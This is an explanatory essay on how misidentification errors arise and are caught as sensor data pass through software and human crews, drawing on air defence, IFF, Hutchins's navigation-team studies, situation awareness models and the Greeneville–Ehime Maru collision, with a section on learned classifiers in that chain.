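# Locating errors when perception is split between machines and human crews

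## How sensors, software and a crew share the work of identifying a contact

Air defence crews usually cannot see the aircraft they identify. On a warship they work in the combat information centre, where sensor data are turned into displays, reports and orders. The crew of a land-based missile battery does the same job from consoles in a shelter. Radar detects an object, software tracks and labels it, operators read the label and report it, and a commander acts on the reports. An error can enter at any of these steps, and the commander may be unable to tell the resulting false report from a true one. In the best-known case, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after mistaking it for a fighter.

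In *Avoiding Fratricide*, part of a study of friendly fire for Congress, the US Office of Technology Assessment (1993) found that very few incidents resulted from mechanical malfunction alone. Almost all resulted from deliberate but mistaken human decisions, and in most cases correct information at any one step would have prevented the incident.

Researchers who study such chains often begin from distributed cognition, the view that people, instruments and displays carry out a task such as identifying an aircraft as one system, which should be studied as a whole. The idea comes from Edwin Hutchins, who developed it mainly through the example of a US Navy ship's navigation team. *Channels and Substrates* (Elmqvist, Ritsos and Butcher, 2026) describes that team's work as a series of transformations across charts, instruments, spoken reports and mental arithmetic, in which no single member has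 all the knowledge needed. A representation is anything in the chain that stands for the outside world, such as an echo, a screen symbol or a sentence. Propagation occurs when a representation passes from one part of the system to the next, usually changing form. The entry point of an error is the first place where a representation differs from ground truth, which is what was actually there.

### One aircraft, from echo to decision

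In an invented example, a civil cargo aircraft is flying towards a destroyer in a tense but peaceful strait at 420 knots, or seven nautical miles a minute. Its transponder, the radio set that answers identification queries, has failed. The ship's radar detects the aircraft at 63 miles, nine minutes away. If the captain wants to decide before it comes within 21 miles, the sensors, software and crew have six minutes in total. That total follows from the speed and distances, but the split between steps below is a plausible guess. In a close engagement, the whole process may have to take only a few seconds.

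| Step | Who or what interprets | Added | Dropped | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Radar and signal processor | Range, bearing, height | Weak echoes and presumed clutter | 5 |
| Track and track number | Tracking software | Course, speed, a name for the object | The separate echoes | 15 |
| IFF query | Interrogator and transponder | A code, or silence | The reason for silence | Under 1 |
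| Data link | Software on each ship | Other ships' tracks | The raw data behind them | 10 |
| Identity label | Operator or software | One category | The grounds for choosing it | 30 |
| Operator's reading | Operator | A story about what the aircraft is doing | Most of the other tracks | 60 |
| Spoken report | Speaker and listener | Emphasis, urgency | Whatever goes unsaid | 15 |
| Decision | Commander | Intent, permission | Doubts that nobody reported | 225 |

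The early steps discard the most data. *History of BGAAWC/FACT* (Lee, Lundy and Krill, 2002), an account of naval air defence work at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, gives figures for one shipboard radar processor of the 1980s. A full turn of the antenna could produce 20 million samples. A threshold that adapted to conditions cut these to about 4,000 hits, further filtering left 1,200, merging neighbouring hits left 900 candidate objects, and the tracker produced 140 track updates. Software made each of these cuts without human review. People had not done better with the older equipment, because operators often turned down the radar's sensitivity to keep false tracks off the screen and then missed some of the aircraft and missiles they were meant to detect.

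Detections that survive become a track, the software's running record of one object. Under *JP 3-01*, the US joint doctrine on countering air and missile threats, a machine process or a human operator must evaluate a sensor's detection before it counts as a track. Suppose the software gives the cargo aircraft the number 2317, and the crew uses that number to refer to it from then on. If the tracker moves the number to another aircraft when their paths cross, every later statement about 2317 may be accurate but concern the wrong aircraft.

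Ships and aircraft then pool their tracks over a shared radio network called a data link. On Link-11, the older naval link that Lee and colleagues describe, one unit at a time reports each track, and the others display what it sends. Five screens may therefore agree because they all show one ship's reading, in which case their agreement feels like confirmation but doesn't confirm the reading.

Sharing tracks can also make one aircraft appear as several. In the 1980s ships knew their own positions only to within a few miles, so two ships tracking the same aircraft could put two symbols on everyone's display. Alignment software raised the rate of correct track matches to at least 98 per cent and kept false matches under 1 per cent. Data lost over the radio also produced duplicate tracks. Lee and colleagues report that across 20 battle group operations the Link-11 radio link stayed reliably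 connected only 61 per cent of the time on average. Sending on several frequencies at once raised this to 97 per cent. These figures are decades old, but *JP 3-01* still warns that participants may not all see the same identity data, so it advises planners to limit the number of identity symbols.

Link-11 carried six symbols: friend, assumed friend, hostile, suspect, unknown and pending. "Pending" means that nobody has evaluated the track yet, while "unknown" means that somebody has but could not identify it. This difference is lost if an operator calls both "unknown" aloud. Operators chose among the six by weighing a track's position, course, speed and height, and its replies to identification queries. The result was a judgement of probable intent, and Lee and colleagues concede that a track heading for the ship without a proper reply could be labelled "hostile" even though its true identity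 often could not be established. So the label on 2317 may reflect both the aircraft's identity and its probable intent, and someone who reads only the label cannot separate the two.

The operator then gives a two-second report, "Inbound, no IFF," which omits which queries the ship sent, how often it sent them, and whether anyone checked the equipment.

### What an IFF reply proves

Identification friend or foe (IFF) uses a radio query and reply. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, another chapter of the 1993 study, describes how it works. The ship's interrogator points along the radar beam and sends two pulses at 1.03 gigahertz. The gap between the pulses indicates the mode of the query, with 3 microseconds for Mode 1, 5 for Mode 2 and 8 for Mode 3. The transponder replies at 1.09 gigahertz with two framing pulses and twelve time slots between them. Each slot either contains a pulse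 or is empty, so there are 2¹², or 4,096, possible codes. Over 63 miles, the exchange takes less than a thousandth of a second.

| Mode | Users | What a reply gives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Military | Mission or general function, 32 codes |
| 2 | Military | The individual aircraft or ship, 4,096 codes |
| 3, or civil A | Both | An air traffic control code, 4,096 codes |
| C | Both | Height by air pressure, in steps of 100 feet |
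| 4 | Military | Encrypted proof of friendly status |
| 5 | Military | The same, with newer encryption and data exchange |

Mode 5 is the current military standard in the United States. According to Asia Times, its codes change every few seconds, whereas Mode 4's changed once a day, and American forces had until June 2020 to convert. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office, DOT&E, lists Aegis warships and Patriot batteries among Mode 5's users.

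All of this identifies friends. An enemy might fake an unencrypted reply by recording or guessing a valid one, but a correct encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly. The lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. The aircraft may be a neutral, which cannot answer a military mode. Its transponder may be faulty, or an enemy may be jamming the signal. The pilot may also have switched the transponder off. Several experienced American pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that they did this when they entered enemy airspace over Vietnam, because they feared a query would give away their position. Yet *Identification Equipment*, a chapter of a US Navy training manual, says that an aircraft that does not respond is classified as "unknown" or "hostile", which lead to very different actions.

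In peacetime, a track's radio silence is weak evidence that it is hostile. Lee and colleagues suggest that where most traffic is commercial, perhaps one track in 100,000 or more intends harm. If every attacker stays silent and one harmless aircraft in a hundred does too, 100,000 tracks will include about 1,000 silent harmless aircraft and one silent attacker, so a silent track is hostile roughly once in a thousand times. The one-in-a-hundred rate is an assumption, and war would change both numbers, but the probability that a silent track is hostile still depends far more on the mix of traffic than on the silence.

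### How rules of engagement turn doubt into permission

Rules of engagement are orders from higher authority that state when and within what limits a force may fight. American commanders always keep the right and the duty to defend their unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. They should try to calm the situation first if time permits. In all other cases, the rules must specify what a crew does about an aircraft it cannot identify.

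*Avoiding Fratricide* contrasts two defaults. Navy fighters protecting an aircraft carrier during hostilities treat an approaching aircraft as hostile unless it can show that it is friendly or at least harmless, because one attacker getting through could cripple the ship. Fighters defending a wide area with several layers of defence behind them assume that an unknown aircraft may be friendly until they have positive evidence against it. Both rest on a comparison of two mistakes, which can be written down. Let p be the probability that the aircraft is hostile, M the cost of letting an attacker through and W the cost of shooting down someone harmless. Firing has the lower expected cost when

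p × M > (1 − p) × W, that is, when p > W / (M + W).

If missing an attacker is nine times as bad as a wrongful shot, the threshold is 10 per cent; if the wrongful shot is nine times as bad, it is 90 per cent. The one-in-a-thousand figure for silence is far below both, so a crew that fires on 2317 must believe much more about it than that it did not answer. Crews don't calculate the threshold at a console, but perceived danger still shifts it. In training exercises, air defence gunners who had just come under attack were much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile.

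*JP 3-01* distinguishes positive identification, based on physical evidence such as IFF, visual recognition or a known point of origin, from procedural identification, based on whether an aircraft follows the airspace rules. Under the latter, a crew may presume an aircraft hostile for breaking the rules if nothing else identifies it. Commanders can accept this weaker standard, and its greater risk of error, when many attackers approach at once. They can also set a weapons control status. In standard usage, "free" lets units fire at anything not identified as friendly, "tight" only at targets identified as hostile, and "hold" only in self-defence or on a direct order. Patriot batteries were under a permanent "hold" against aircraft during the 1991 Gulf War. They shot down no friendly aircraft, despite many intrusions into their zones, and played essentially no part in defence against enemy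 aircraft.

A unit with commit authority may prepare an attack, for instance by sending a fighter to intercept, but only the holder of engagement authority may order fire. An air defence sector or higher level normally holds engagement authority for enemy aircraft, while the smallest firing unit may hold it for cruise missiles and drones. Misclassifying a contact can therefore change who decides whether to fire, as well as what they decide.

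### Errors about the world and errors about the system

A crew can be wrong about the world, such as what contact 2317 is, or about its own system, such as whether its IFF is working. The operator can't tell from the screen whether the cargo aircraft's transponder or the destroyer's interrogator is dead, because no reply appears in either case.

Comparing many tracks usually shows whether a missing reply is due to the aircraft or to the crew's own equipment. If only track 2317 is silent, the cause probably lies with that aircraft. If a known friend nearby is also silent, the crew should suspect its own set. *Identification Equipment* describes a similar clue for another fault, in which one aircraft's replies appear at several bearings at once. If this happens to more than one target, the ship's interrogator is probably at fault. Some faults also trigger alarm lights.

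Replies in Modes 1, 2, 3 and C do not indicate their mode, so the equipment can identify it only from its stored record of the query it just sent. An operator who is mistaken about the mode in use can take a genuine civil code for a military one. This error about the system leads to an error about the aircraft, and querying the aircraft again will not correct it because the operator will misread the second reply in the same way.

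### The same chain with a learned model

Software was labelling aircraft long before machine learning. The Applied Physics Laboratory's AutoID, first installed on the carrier USS Forrestal, applied rules written by operators, using speed, height, IFF replies and a world map of borders and commercial airways. Anyone who doubted a label could read the rule behind it. In one staged test, five aircraft were to attack the ship. At one moment the display showed five tracks in the threat sector, four marked hostile and one unknown. A picture taken three and a half minutes later showed that the unknown track was an airliner and the fifth attacker was late, so AutoID had not mislabelled an attacker. This was a single test, reported by the laboratory that built the system.

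When a learned model does the labelling, the chain becomes an AI pipeline, in which one or more trained models detect, label, rank or summarise data before a person decides. The model takes in the track's history, the IFF replies and perhaps the fine structure of the radar echo, and returns a label with a score, such as "hostile, 0.87". The operator who used to weigh speed, height and position now also weighs the model's conclusion about them. Because the model learned its criteria from examples, the grounds for that conclusion are harder to recover than a written rule.

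An error can now originate months before the flight, in the choice of training examples. Older work on recognising aircraft by radar had a similar problem. Spinning engine blades leave a recognisable mark on a radar echo, but the mark identifies the engine, and the Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport use the same one. High-resolution radar promised more detail but needed a catalogue of every potentially hostile type from every angle. A learned model replaces the catalogue with training data, and an ordinary classifier will assign one of its known labels to an aircraft even if the data lacked that type or angle. Crews can use test switches and warning lights to check whether their IFF is working, but they have no such indicator for whether a model works on this kind of traffic, in this strait, today, and a high score does not establish that it does. *JP 3-01* already lists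 friendly fire, attacks on civilians and accidental protection for the enemy as general hazards of automatic identification.

### The evidence and its limits

Accident investigations, which draw on recorded data and sworn testimony, provide the fullest record of particular chains, but they cover only failures that somebody noticed. *Avoiding Fratricide* points out that in the Second World War a unit could fire on its own side without shooter or victim realising it. In 1991 only American tanks fired depleted uranium shells, which leave a detectable trace, so a quick test exposed mistakes that would have gone unnoticed in earlier wars. Accident files also omit correct decisions, such as when crews left silent cargo aircraft alone.

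Observers who sit with working crews see them succeed at routine work and catch small errors in time. But these observers watch few crews and are unlikely to be aboard when a fatal misidentification happens. Controlled experiments can vary one thing at a time, such as whether the machine's label is right, but their participants are in no danger and encounter hostile aircraft far more often than once in 100,000 tracks.

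Models for tracing error organize a complicated record, but they cannot always apportion blame. In one computer simulation of land combat, friendly fire disappeared when forces had perfect knowledge of the battlefield, and also when they had perfect identification friend or foe (IFF) instead, so the lack of either could count as the whole cause. Records of AI systems in use are the most direct evidence on learned models, but armed forces and manufacturers decide how much of them anyone else can read. Legal and moral argument can establish who ought to answer for a death, but the facts of the case must come from one of the other sources.

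## What observers of working crews found about how errors are made and caught

In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), Hutchins traces his navigation study to a day in November 1980 that he spent mostly on the navigation bridge of a US Navy ship, which he had boarded to study its steam plant operators. He and the psychologist Colleen Seifert later watched navigation teams on several ships during real operations and taped the work on three of them. In *Learning from Error* (1989), Seifert and Hutchins report that the teams made errors at a surprisingly high rate. The teams corrected virtually all of them before the result went any further, so neither the finished work nor an accident file would show how many there had been.

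### The path of a bearing

One person usually navigates a ship in open water, but near a harbour the work becomes too much for one person and a team of up to ten takes over. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describe the routine on a helicopter carrier that Hutchins calls the USS Palau, as it passed through San Diego harbour.

A cycle starts about every three minutes, when a crew member announces over the intercom that it is time to take sightings. Two observers on opposite sides of the ship sight three landmarks the team has already picked. Each uses a telescopic sight with a compass scale to read a landmark's bearing, its direction in degrees clockwise from north. The observer speaks the number into the intercom. A recorder on the bridge writes it in the log and repeats it aloud, and the plotter sets it on a tool like a protractor and draws a line on the chart. The ship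 lies where the three lines cross. Another sailor measures the depth of the water at the same time.

The direction of a lighthouse becomes a number on a scale, then speech, then handwriting, then speech again, and then a pencil line. Somebody can misread, mishear, miswrite or misplace it at any step.

The third line exposes many such errors. Two bearings will nearly always cross somewhere on the chart, even when one is wrong. Three accurate bearings form a small triangle, and one bad bearing makes the triangle larger. Three miles from a landmark, a one-degree error moves the line about a hundred yards and a ten-degree error moves it about half a mile, so the plotter notices large misreadings far more easily than small ones.

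This check can miss a compass error, which shifts all three bearings by the same amount. The error usually makes the triangle larger, but if the ship and the three landmarks lie on one circle, the lines still meet at a single point in the wrong place. The bearings are then common-source reports, like the five screens that all show one ship's reading.

A contributor to *The Technology of Team Navigation*, a discussion on the mariners' forum gCaptain, saw the work done on US Navy bridges between 1972 and 1987 and found Hutchins's account accurate, but pointed out that a second team in the combat information centre was plotting the ship's position by radar at the same time. Radar measures the distance to the shore without using the compass, so a fix from radar distances can differ from the visual one when the compass is at fault.

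### What exposed the errors

Seifert and Hutchins conclude that catching an error requires someone to see or hear it, know enough to recognise it, pay attention at the right moment, and think about the work in a way that makes the error stand out.

The intercom and the recorder's habit of repeating each number aloud let people with other jobs hear the bearings. Many corrections came from team members who were monitoring the people around them. Each member seemed to take responsibility for their own job and for any other part of the process they could contribute to.

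The order in which sailors learned the jobs gave them the knowledge they needed to trace errors, apparently without anyone having planned it. Novices started by gathering readings and later moved up to processing them. The readings also passed from gatherers to processors, so whoever received a suspicious number had usually done the job that produced it and could guess what went wrong.

Such experience also lets an experienced sailor see how a novice is thinking. In one exchange, a novice had to work out at noon how far west the ship could go and still be back in harbour by four o'clock. He marked off four hours' travel from the harbour entrance. A more experienced sailor objected that the ship could not go on to that mark and return in time. If the ship makes 10 knots and is already 10 miles out, the trip home from there takes one hour. That leaves three hours for going farther west and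 coming back to the same point, so the ship can continue for an hour and a half and turn back at 25 miles. The novice's mark would be at 40 miles, and a ship that went that far would get home at seven.

The observers at the sights were worse placed to catch mistakes. For them a bearing could be just three digits on a scale, and Seifert and Hutchins compare them to "meter readers". An observer who pictured the direction would notice a reading that pointed out to sea instead of at the lighthouse, but the job didn't require picturing it. Implausible numbers therefore went on to the plotter, who had to turn the digits back into directions. Showing the observers the full compass circle might help them catch their own errors, but it might also influence what they see, because an observer who knows which reading is plausible may start to find it on the scale. Air defence has the same trade-off,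 since an operator who knows what the commander expects can reject an absurd label but can also read the expected one into an ambiguous track.

Some ships appointed an evaluator, a qualified navigator who monitored the calculation but did none of it. This gives the team someone with attention to spare, but it leaves one fewer skilled person to do the work, and the evaluator often finds an error later than someone doing the work could have. The stress of a heavy workload may lead people to make more errors and leave them less attention for catching one another's.

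Unreliable steps can produce a reliable result when people check them independently. *Learning from Error* contains no error counts, so the numbers here are hypothetical. Suppose one reading in ten is wrong, and each of two people further along catches nine errors in ten. If they judge independently, one reading in a thousand gets through wrong. If the second person merely goes along with the first, one in a hundred does, the same as with a single checker. In an air defence crew whose members all rely on the same label, extra checkers similarly add no protection.

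### When the compass failed

Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, examines what a team did when its routine became impossible. The Palau's steam plant failed as the ship was entering harbour. The ship lost propulsion, its steering suffered, and the gyrocompass, the powered instrument that gave the observers true north, stopped working. They could still measure a landmark's direction from the ship's bow, but the plotter needed its direction from north. To get that, the team had to add four numbers:

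true bearing = magnetic compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing.

Deviation corrects for the effect of the ship's steel on the magnetic compass, and variation corrects for the local difference between magnetic and true north. If the compass reads 40 degrees, deviation adds 2 degrees, variation adds 14, and the landmark lies 75 degrees to the right of the bow, then the landmark's true bearing is 131 degrees.

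Calculating the bearings of three landmarks separately takes nine additions in every cycle. A team that first adds the heading and its two corrections needs only five, two for that sum and one for each landmark. It also matters who does which addition, and when. Leaving out a correction shifts every bearing by the same amount, the kind of error the triangle shows least reliably.

The team searched rather chaotically through different ways of doing the calculations and dividing them up before settling into a stable arrangement. Some of it came from deliberate thought, but much of the division of labour arose as individuals adjusted to what the people beside them were doing. Hutchins argues that the team was using the solution before any member had understood it. The ship anchored safely, but this single episode does not show how often crews in the same trouble fail to find an arrangement that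 works.

### One altitude in a cockpit

Hutchins and Tove Klausen applied the same approach to an airline crew in a flight simulator. They followed the altitude to which air traffic control had cleared the aircraft. The controller gives the altitude over the radio, where more than one crew member can hear it, and one pilot reads it back so the controller can correct any mistake. A pilot also sets it on the altitude alerter, a device that displays the selected altitude and warns the crew as the aircraft approaches or leaves it. The altitude is now in the pilots' memories and on the instrument panel, and the crew can compare it with the altimeter as the aircraft climbs.

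These copies protect the crew against forgetting and mishearing. But if the controller gave the wrong altitude, the readback and the alerter will both match it.

### Who holds which information

Neville Stanton and colleagues applied distributed cognition to military control rooms, including those on warships. They studied situation awareness, which is roughly a grasp of what is going on. Mica Endsley defines it in three levels: perceiving the relevant things, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, 2006) treats situation awareness as belonging to the whole system rather than to the individual. In their view, each person or machine has its own awareness, which may differ greatly from the others' but must be compatible with them.

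*Is it really better to share* presents the propositional network, the method that goes with this view. An analyst goes through what the crew said and did, picks out the things they needed to know about, and links them according to how they are related. The analyst can then mark who or what was using each item at each stage. For the cargo aircraft in the invented strait, a network might link "track 2317" to "no IFF reply", and "no IFF reply" to both "transponder" and "interrogator". If a technician knows that the interrogator is faulty and the captain doesn't, the network will show that someone aboard had the decisive fact but no report of it reached the captain.

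Stewart and Stanton, in *Distributed situation awareness in an airborne warning and control system* (2008), used such networks to study the crew of an E-3D Sentry, a Royal Air Force radar aircraft that builds up a picture of the air battle and passes it to fighters and ground staff. They collected data during simulated battles, including the crew's communications and their actions at critical decision points. The E-3D's task has eleven phases, among them taking up station, managing the battle and defending the aircraft itself. The content of the awareness and where it was held changed from phase to phase. A supervisor therefore has no single copy of the picture to check, and a fact can be lost when the work passes to someone else.

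Giving everyone the same picture of the situation would not necessarily fix this. It takes time, and it can remove the independence that made two checkers better than one. But differences between crew members are useful only if somebody notices when two views conflict, and it is hard for the crew themselves to judge whether their views are compatible.

The networks have a more basic weakness for tracing error because they record the information a crew was using, whether or not it was true. An entry such as "identity: hostile" looks the same whether the aircraft is hostile or an airliner. In a simulation, analysts can check each item for accuracy because the designers know what every track is. Two analysts might also disagree about which remarks refer to the same item. Finding where an error entered requires knowing the order of events as well as the links between ideas, and Miller and Shattuck's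 six-stage model addresses that need more directly.

### Whether a system can think

Stanton's 2016 conference paper, *Distributed Situation Awareness*, describes the theory as showing how systems might have awareness. The obvious objection is that only individuals perceive and think, and that an unattended console is aware of nothing.

In *Cognition, Distributed* (2001), Hutchins describes a navigator who has to find the speed of a ship that covered 4,000 yards in 7 minutes. Doing this on paper takes some algebra, but it is much easier with a nomogram, a printed chart with scales for distance, time and speed. The navigator lays a straight edge across the two known values and reads about 17 knots off the third scale. Lining up marks and reading a scale is enough to do the division correctly, and it rules out some errors that are possible in algebra. Hutchins argues that processes inside the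 navigator can't account for the calculation by themselves, and that a group can likewise have cognitive properties that differ from those of its members.

The sociologist Bruno Latour, another contributor to the *Review Symposium*, went further and read the book as showing that cognition has nothing to do with individual minds and consists of representations passing from one medium to another. But he thought Hutchins was naive to expect better evidence to persuade psychologists, because in Latour's view their discipline exists to place thought inside a conscious, responsible individual. An inquiry into a shootdown is under similar pressure to focus on an individual, because it can question people such as the captain but not the control room as a whole.

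Button (1997), in *Book Review*, admired Hutchins's description of the work but rejected the theory around it. Button argued that the account of what the navigators do would be just as convincing without any talk of computation. Button also thought the computer was a bad model of the mind and saw no gain in extending it to groups.

Button is right that much of the description holds without the theory, and so do the findings about error. A team has an error rate in much the same way that a factory has an output. Researchers can measure that rate, change who hears the intercom, and measure it again without deciding whether the team has a mind.

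The choice of words matters more when machines hold the information. In Endsley's account of teams, each member needs to know only what their own role requires, so both schools can give similar advice about who should know what. But if the tracking software had stored a fact that nobody read, an investigator using Stanton's vocabulary could write that the system was aware of it, and a reader could miss that no person knew.

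### From harbour to combat, and to crews with AI

The navigation findings rest on the judgement of two observers. Hutchins's years of experience as an ocean navigator helped him recognise errors, but the record leaves out any error that neither the crew nor the observers noticed. "Virtually all" therefore refers only to errors that somebody eventually noticed.

A navigation team also gets evidence of its errors that an air defence crew may not. The team takes a new fix three minutes after a bad one, and it can see the shore. An air defence crew that has labelled an airliner hostile may receive nothing that contradicts the label before it fires.

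Danger may also weaken the habits that helped the crew of the Palau catch errors. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which paramedics treated a simulated cardiac patient. Under high stress they still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but they communicated less well, remembered less of the case and performed worse overall. If combat has the same effect, a crew could follow its firing procedure correctly but stop catching one another's mistakes.

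Hou and colleagues interviewed 25 American ambulance clinicians about the technology they use now and the AI tools they expect. Ambulance work resembles control-room work because dispatchers, paramedics and hospital staff each have part of the information and must act quickly. The clinicians saw possible benefits, such as better triage, but worried that AI would be unreliable, miss the context of a scene, add steps to their work and reduce their autonomy. They also raised legal and privacy concerns. These are predictions by people who know the job, and observing crews that use such tools could still prove them wrong. Laboratory experiments test a related worry, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite conflicting evidence.

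Hutchins's work suggests a further problem that the interviews could not measure. The Palau's plotter had once read bearings and knew what mistakes a reader makes. If a learned model takes over the lowest job in the chain, the crew will eventually consist of people who have never done that job. They may still notice an odd label, but they won't be able to draw on having made the same mistake to work out its cause. And if the model sends its labels straight to a screen, the rest of the crew can't catch errors by overhearing them.

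## Models for tracing a false belief to its source

Shattuck and Miller, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, developed the Dynamic Model of Situated Cognition, which, unlike Stanton's networks, follows information in order from the outside world through equipment and people to a decision. Their 2006 paper, *Extending Naturalistic Decision Making to Complex Organizations*, gives the fullest account of it. "Situated" means that thinking depends on its setting, including the available tools. Earlier studies of experienced decision makers usually began with the data on the screen, so they could miss errors the equipment had already made.

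### Six stages and three lenses

| Stage | Contents | How an error can enter | Where an investigator can look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. World | Everything actually there | It can't, by definition | Reconstruction after the event |
| 2. Sensors | What the equipment detects | Gaps in coverage, faults, deception | Sensor logs |
| 3. Display | What the decision maker's screen shows | Filters, faulty merging of data, poor design | Screen settings, system records |
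| 4. Perception | What the decision maker notices | Attention elsewhere | Eye tracking, interviews |
| 5. Comprehension | What the decision maker thinks it means | Wrong grouping or explanation | Voice recordings, sketches |
| 6. Projection | What the decision maker expects next | Wrong forecast | Voice recordings, interviews |

The last three stages match Mica Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. The first three cover the equipment, and a failure there can look like inattention. In a military experiment that Shattuck and Miller describe, a command system produced more than 9,000 alerts in 90 minutes for four people in one vehicle. Each had set up a screen without consulting the others, and together the screens showed only a few hundred alerts, many of them on several screens. Better sensors would not have helped, because the system already had the information.

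The model also has three "lenses", which represent what shapes a person's interpretation. Lens A, between display and perception, directs attention. Lens B influences how the person organises data into meaning, and lens C guides the forecast. All three contain the same six things: the person's traits and current state (such as fatigue), social factors, the local situation, the plan, general guidelines, and experience. Training, expectation and orders can therefore affect every step. An operator who has just heard a warning of air attack may notice a silent track sooner, read its silence as concealment, and expect it to fire.

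Comprehension and projection feed back into the earlier stages and into the lenses. A commander who predicts that an enemy unit will move may send a drone to watch it, which changes what the sensors detect and may correct the prediction. But a commander who already believes the unit is in a certain place may start looking for data that confirm that belief, which can entrench an error.

Other people's remarks enter just before lens A, so the listener's opinion of the speaker affects how much a remark counts. Shattuck and Miller also separate accuracy from certainty, since a decision maker who is wrong has little reason to look again unless they are unsure.

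### The Greeneville and the Ehime Maru

On 9 February 2001, the submarine USS Greeneville took 16 civilian guests on a day cruise off Hawaii. The crew's last demonstration was an emergency surfacing, in which compressed air forces water out of the ballast tanks and the submarine shoots upwards. The Greeneville came up under the Ehime Maru, a Japanese ship on which high-school students learned commercial fishing. The ship sank in less than ten minutes, and nine of the 35 people aboard died.

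Shattuck and Miller chose this collision to demonstrate their model, and two investigations let readers check their account. *Court of Inquiry into the Circumstances Surrounding the Collision Between USS Greeneville* (Nathman, Sullivan and colleagues, 2001), written for the Navy, reconstructs the approach from second-by-second sonar and computer records. *Marine Accident Brief* (2005), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, combines those records with shore radar.

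A submerged submarine usually listens for ships instead of sending out sound. Listening gives a ship's bearing but not its distance, course or speed. A fire control technician, whose equipment also serves the weapons, estimates those three values and adjusts them until the predicted bearings match those from sonar.

The Greeneville's sonar picked up the Ehime Maru at 12:32, about 20 nautical miles to the north. The technician first entered the ship as approaching, his usual cautious assumption, but at about 12:58 he changed it to heading away. The ship was approaching at 11 knots. Because the Greeneville was steering north with the ship almost dead ahead, the bearing would barely change whether the ship was approaching or heading away. Nobody changed the estimate from 13:14 to 13:37.

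| Time | Distance in the computer (yards) | Direction in the computer | True distance (yards) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:14 | 15,000 | Away | 15,000 |
| 13:25 | 14,000 | Away | 10,000 |
| 13:31 | 14,000 | Away | 6,000 |
| 13:33 | 15,000 | Away | 5,000 |
| 13:37:18 | 16,000 | Away | 3,000 |
| 13:37:48 | 4,000 | Approaching | 2,500 |
| 13:40 | 3,000 | Approaching | 2,200 |

At about 13:14 the captain checked the sonar room and then the fire control screens, and found they agreed. But the fire control computer took its bearings from sonar, and nobody in the sonar room was working out distances independently, so the agreement did not support the technician's guess about direction.

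The captain then put the submarine through steep climbs, dives and fast turns for the guests. At 13:31 he told the officer of the deck, who was directing the submarine's movements, to reach periscope depth within five minutes. The captain's own standing orders called for preparations that took at least eight minutes. They included a briefing, which the officer skipped, and two stretches of about three minutes on a steady course so that the crew could see how each bearing changed.

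The submarine held its next course for only 90 seconds, and its depth and speed were steady for only about 20 of them. During that time the Ehime Maru's bearing was moving right by 6 degrees a minute. For the same sideways motion, the bearing of a ship three times as far away changes a third as fast, so at the 15,000 yards in the computer it would have moved about 2 degrees a minute. The raw data contained this difference, but the fast turns had jumbled the sonar screens, and the operators had no time to spot it. The captain then ordered a turn that put the submarine on a collision course. The bearing of a ship on a collision course stays constant, as a distant ship's also tends to, and the crew went on assuming that the ship was far away.

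At 13:37:48, with the submarine already rising, the technician updated the estimate to 4,000 yards and approaching. Standing orders required him to report a contact that close, but he was concentrating on a newly detected ship and didn't notice the figure. The submarine spent 66 seconds at periscope depth, although a proper search takes more than three minutes. The officer of the deck and then the captain looked for ships through haze and over a swell of four to six feet, and neither saw the white Ehime Maru.

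At about 13:40 the technician noticed that the computer put the ship 3,000 yards away. He assumed the computer was wrong because nobody had seen a ship, and said nothing. The crew began the emergency surfacing at 13:42:25 and could not stop it after that.

Shattuck and Miller trace the accident through several stages. The repeater screen that normally copied sonar data into the control room was broken, so the display there did not show the ship's approach. The captain's hurry distorted the crew's lenses. When sonar reported the new ship, neither the captain nor the officer of the deck realised that it was new. The captain announced that he had "a good feel for the contact picture", and the technician took this to include the new ship. Finally, they argue, the technician's disbelief fed back from comprehension to the display when he overwrote 4,000 yards with 9,000, which gave the ship an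 impossible speed of 99 knots. Miller and Shattuck's shorter paper, *Applying a Dynamic Model of Situated Cognition to the Investigation of Mishaps*, gives the same order of events.

That last step does not match the computer log. Nathman and colleagues found that the technician entered 9,000 yards at 13:43:48, about 30 seconds after the collision, and that the computer had been showing 3,000 yards before then. The technician told investigators that he made the change just before the surfacing, but the NTSB also dates it after the collision. The 99-knot speed probably came from the geometry, since a distant ship must be moving very fast for its bearing to change quickly.

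Software that rejected impossible speeds would not have prevented the collision, because the false entry would have set off its alarm only after the ship was hit. An automatic warning about any ship within 4,000 yards could have sounded at 13:37:48, more than four and a half minutes before the surfacing began. The overwritten number did not contribute to the collision, but the technician's disbelief still mattered because it kept him silent at 13:40.

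The evidence is much better for the first three stages than for the last three. Logs and radar show the positions of both vessels and the contents of the computer. Evidence of what people noticed and believed comes mainly from testimony, because there were no recordings of the sonar audio or the periscope picture. The captain, for instance, denied being in a hurry, while others described his pace as unusually fast.

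### Errors that add information

In Miller and Shattuck's shorter paper, each technical stage is a subset of the one before. The sensors detect part of the world, and the display shows part of what they detect. Taken literally, this means information can only be lost between stages, but radar can also produce false tracks, and software can give one aircraft's number to another.

Shattuck and Miller's fuller version partly answers this objection. They write that the sensor stage is a subset of the world only "in the best of cases", and their diagram adds shapes at the sensor and display stages that match nothing in the world. These shapes represent data that a flawed algorithm or a deceptive enemy has introduced.

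Some errors still fit poorly in a diagram made of separate shapes. At 13:14 the Greeneville's computer held a real ship at the right bearing and distance but with the wrong course. No object was missing, and no false one had appeared. A similar mix-up affected the inquiry. A sonar technician testified that he had worried about a contact called S-10, but sonar had lost S-10 well before the time he described, and the court concluded that he meant S-12. He may have remembered the worry accurately even though he attached it to the wrong ship.

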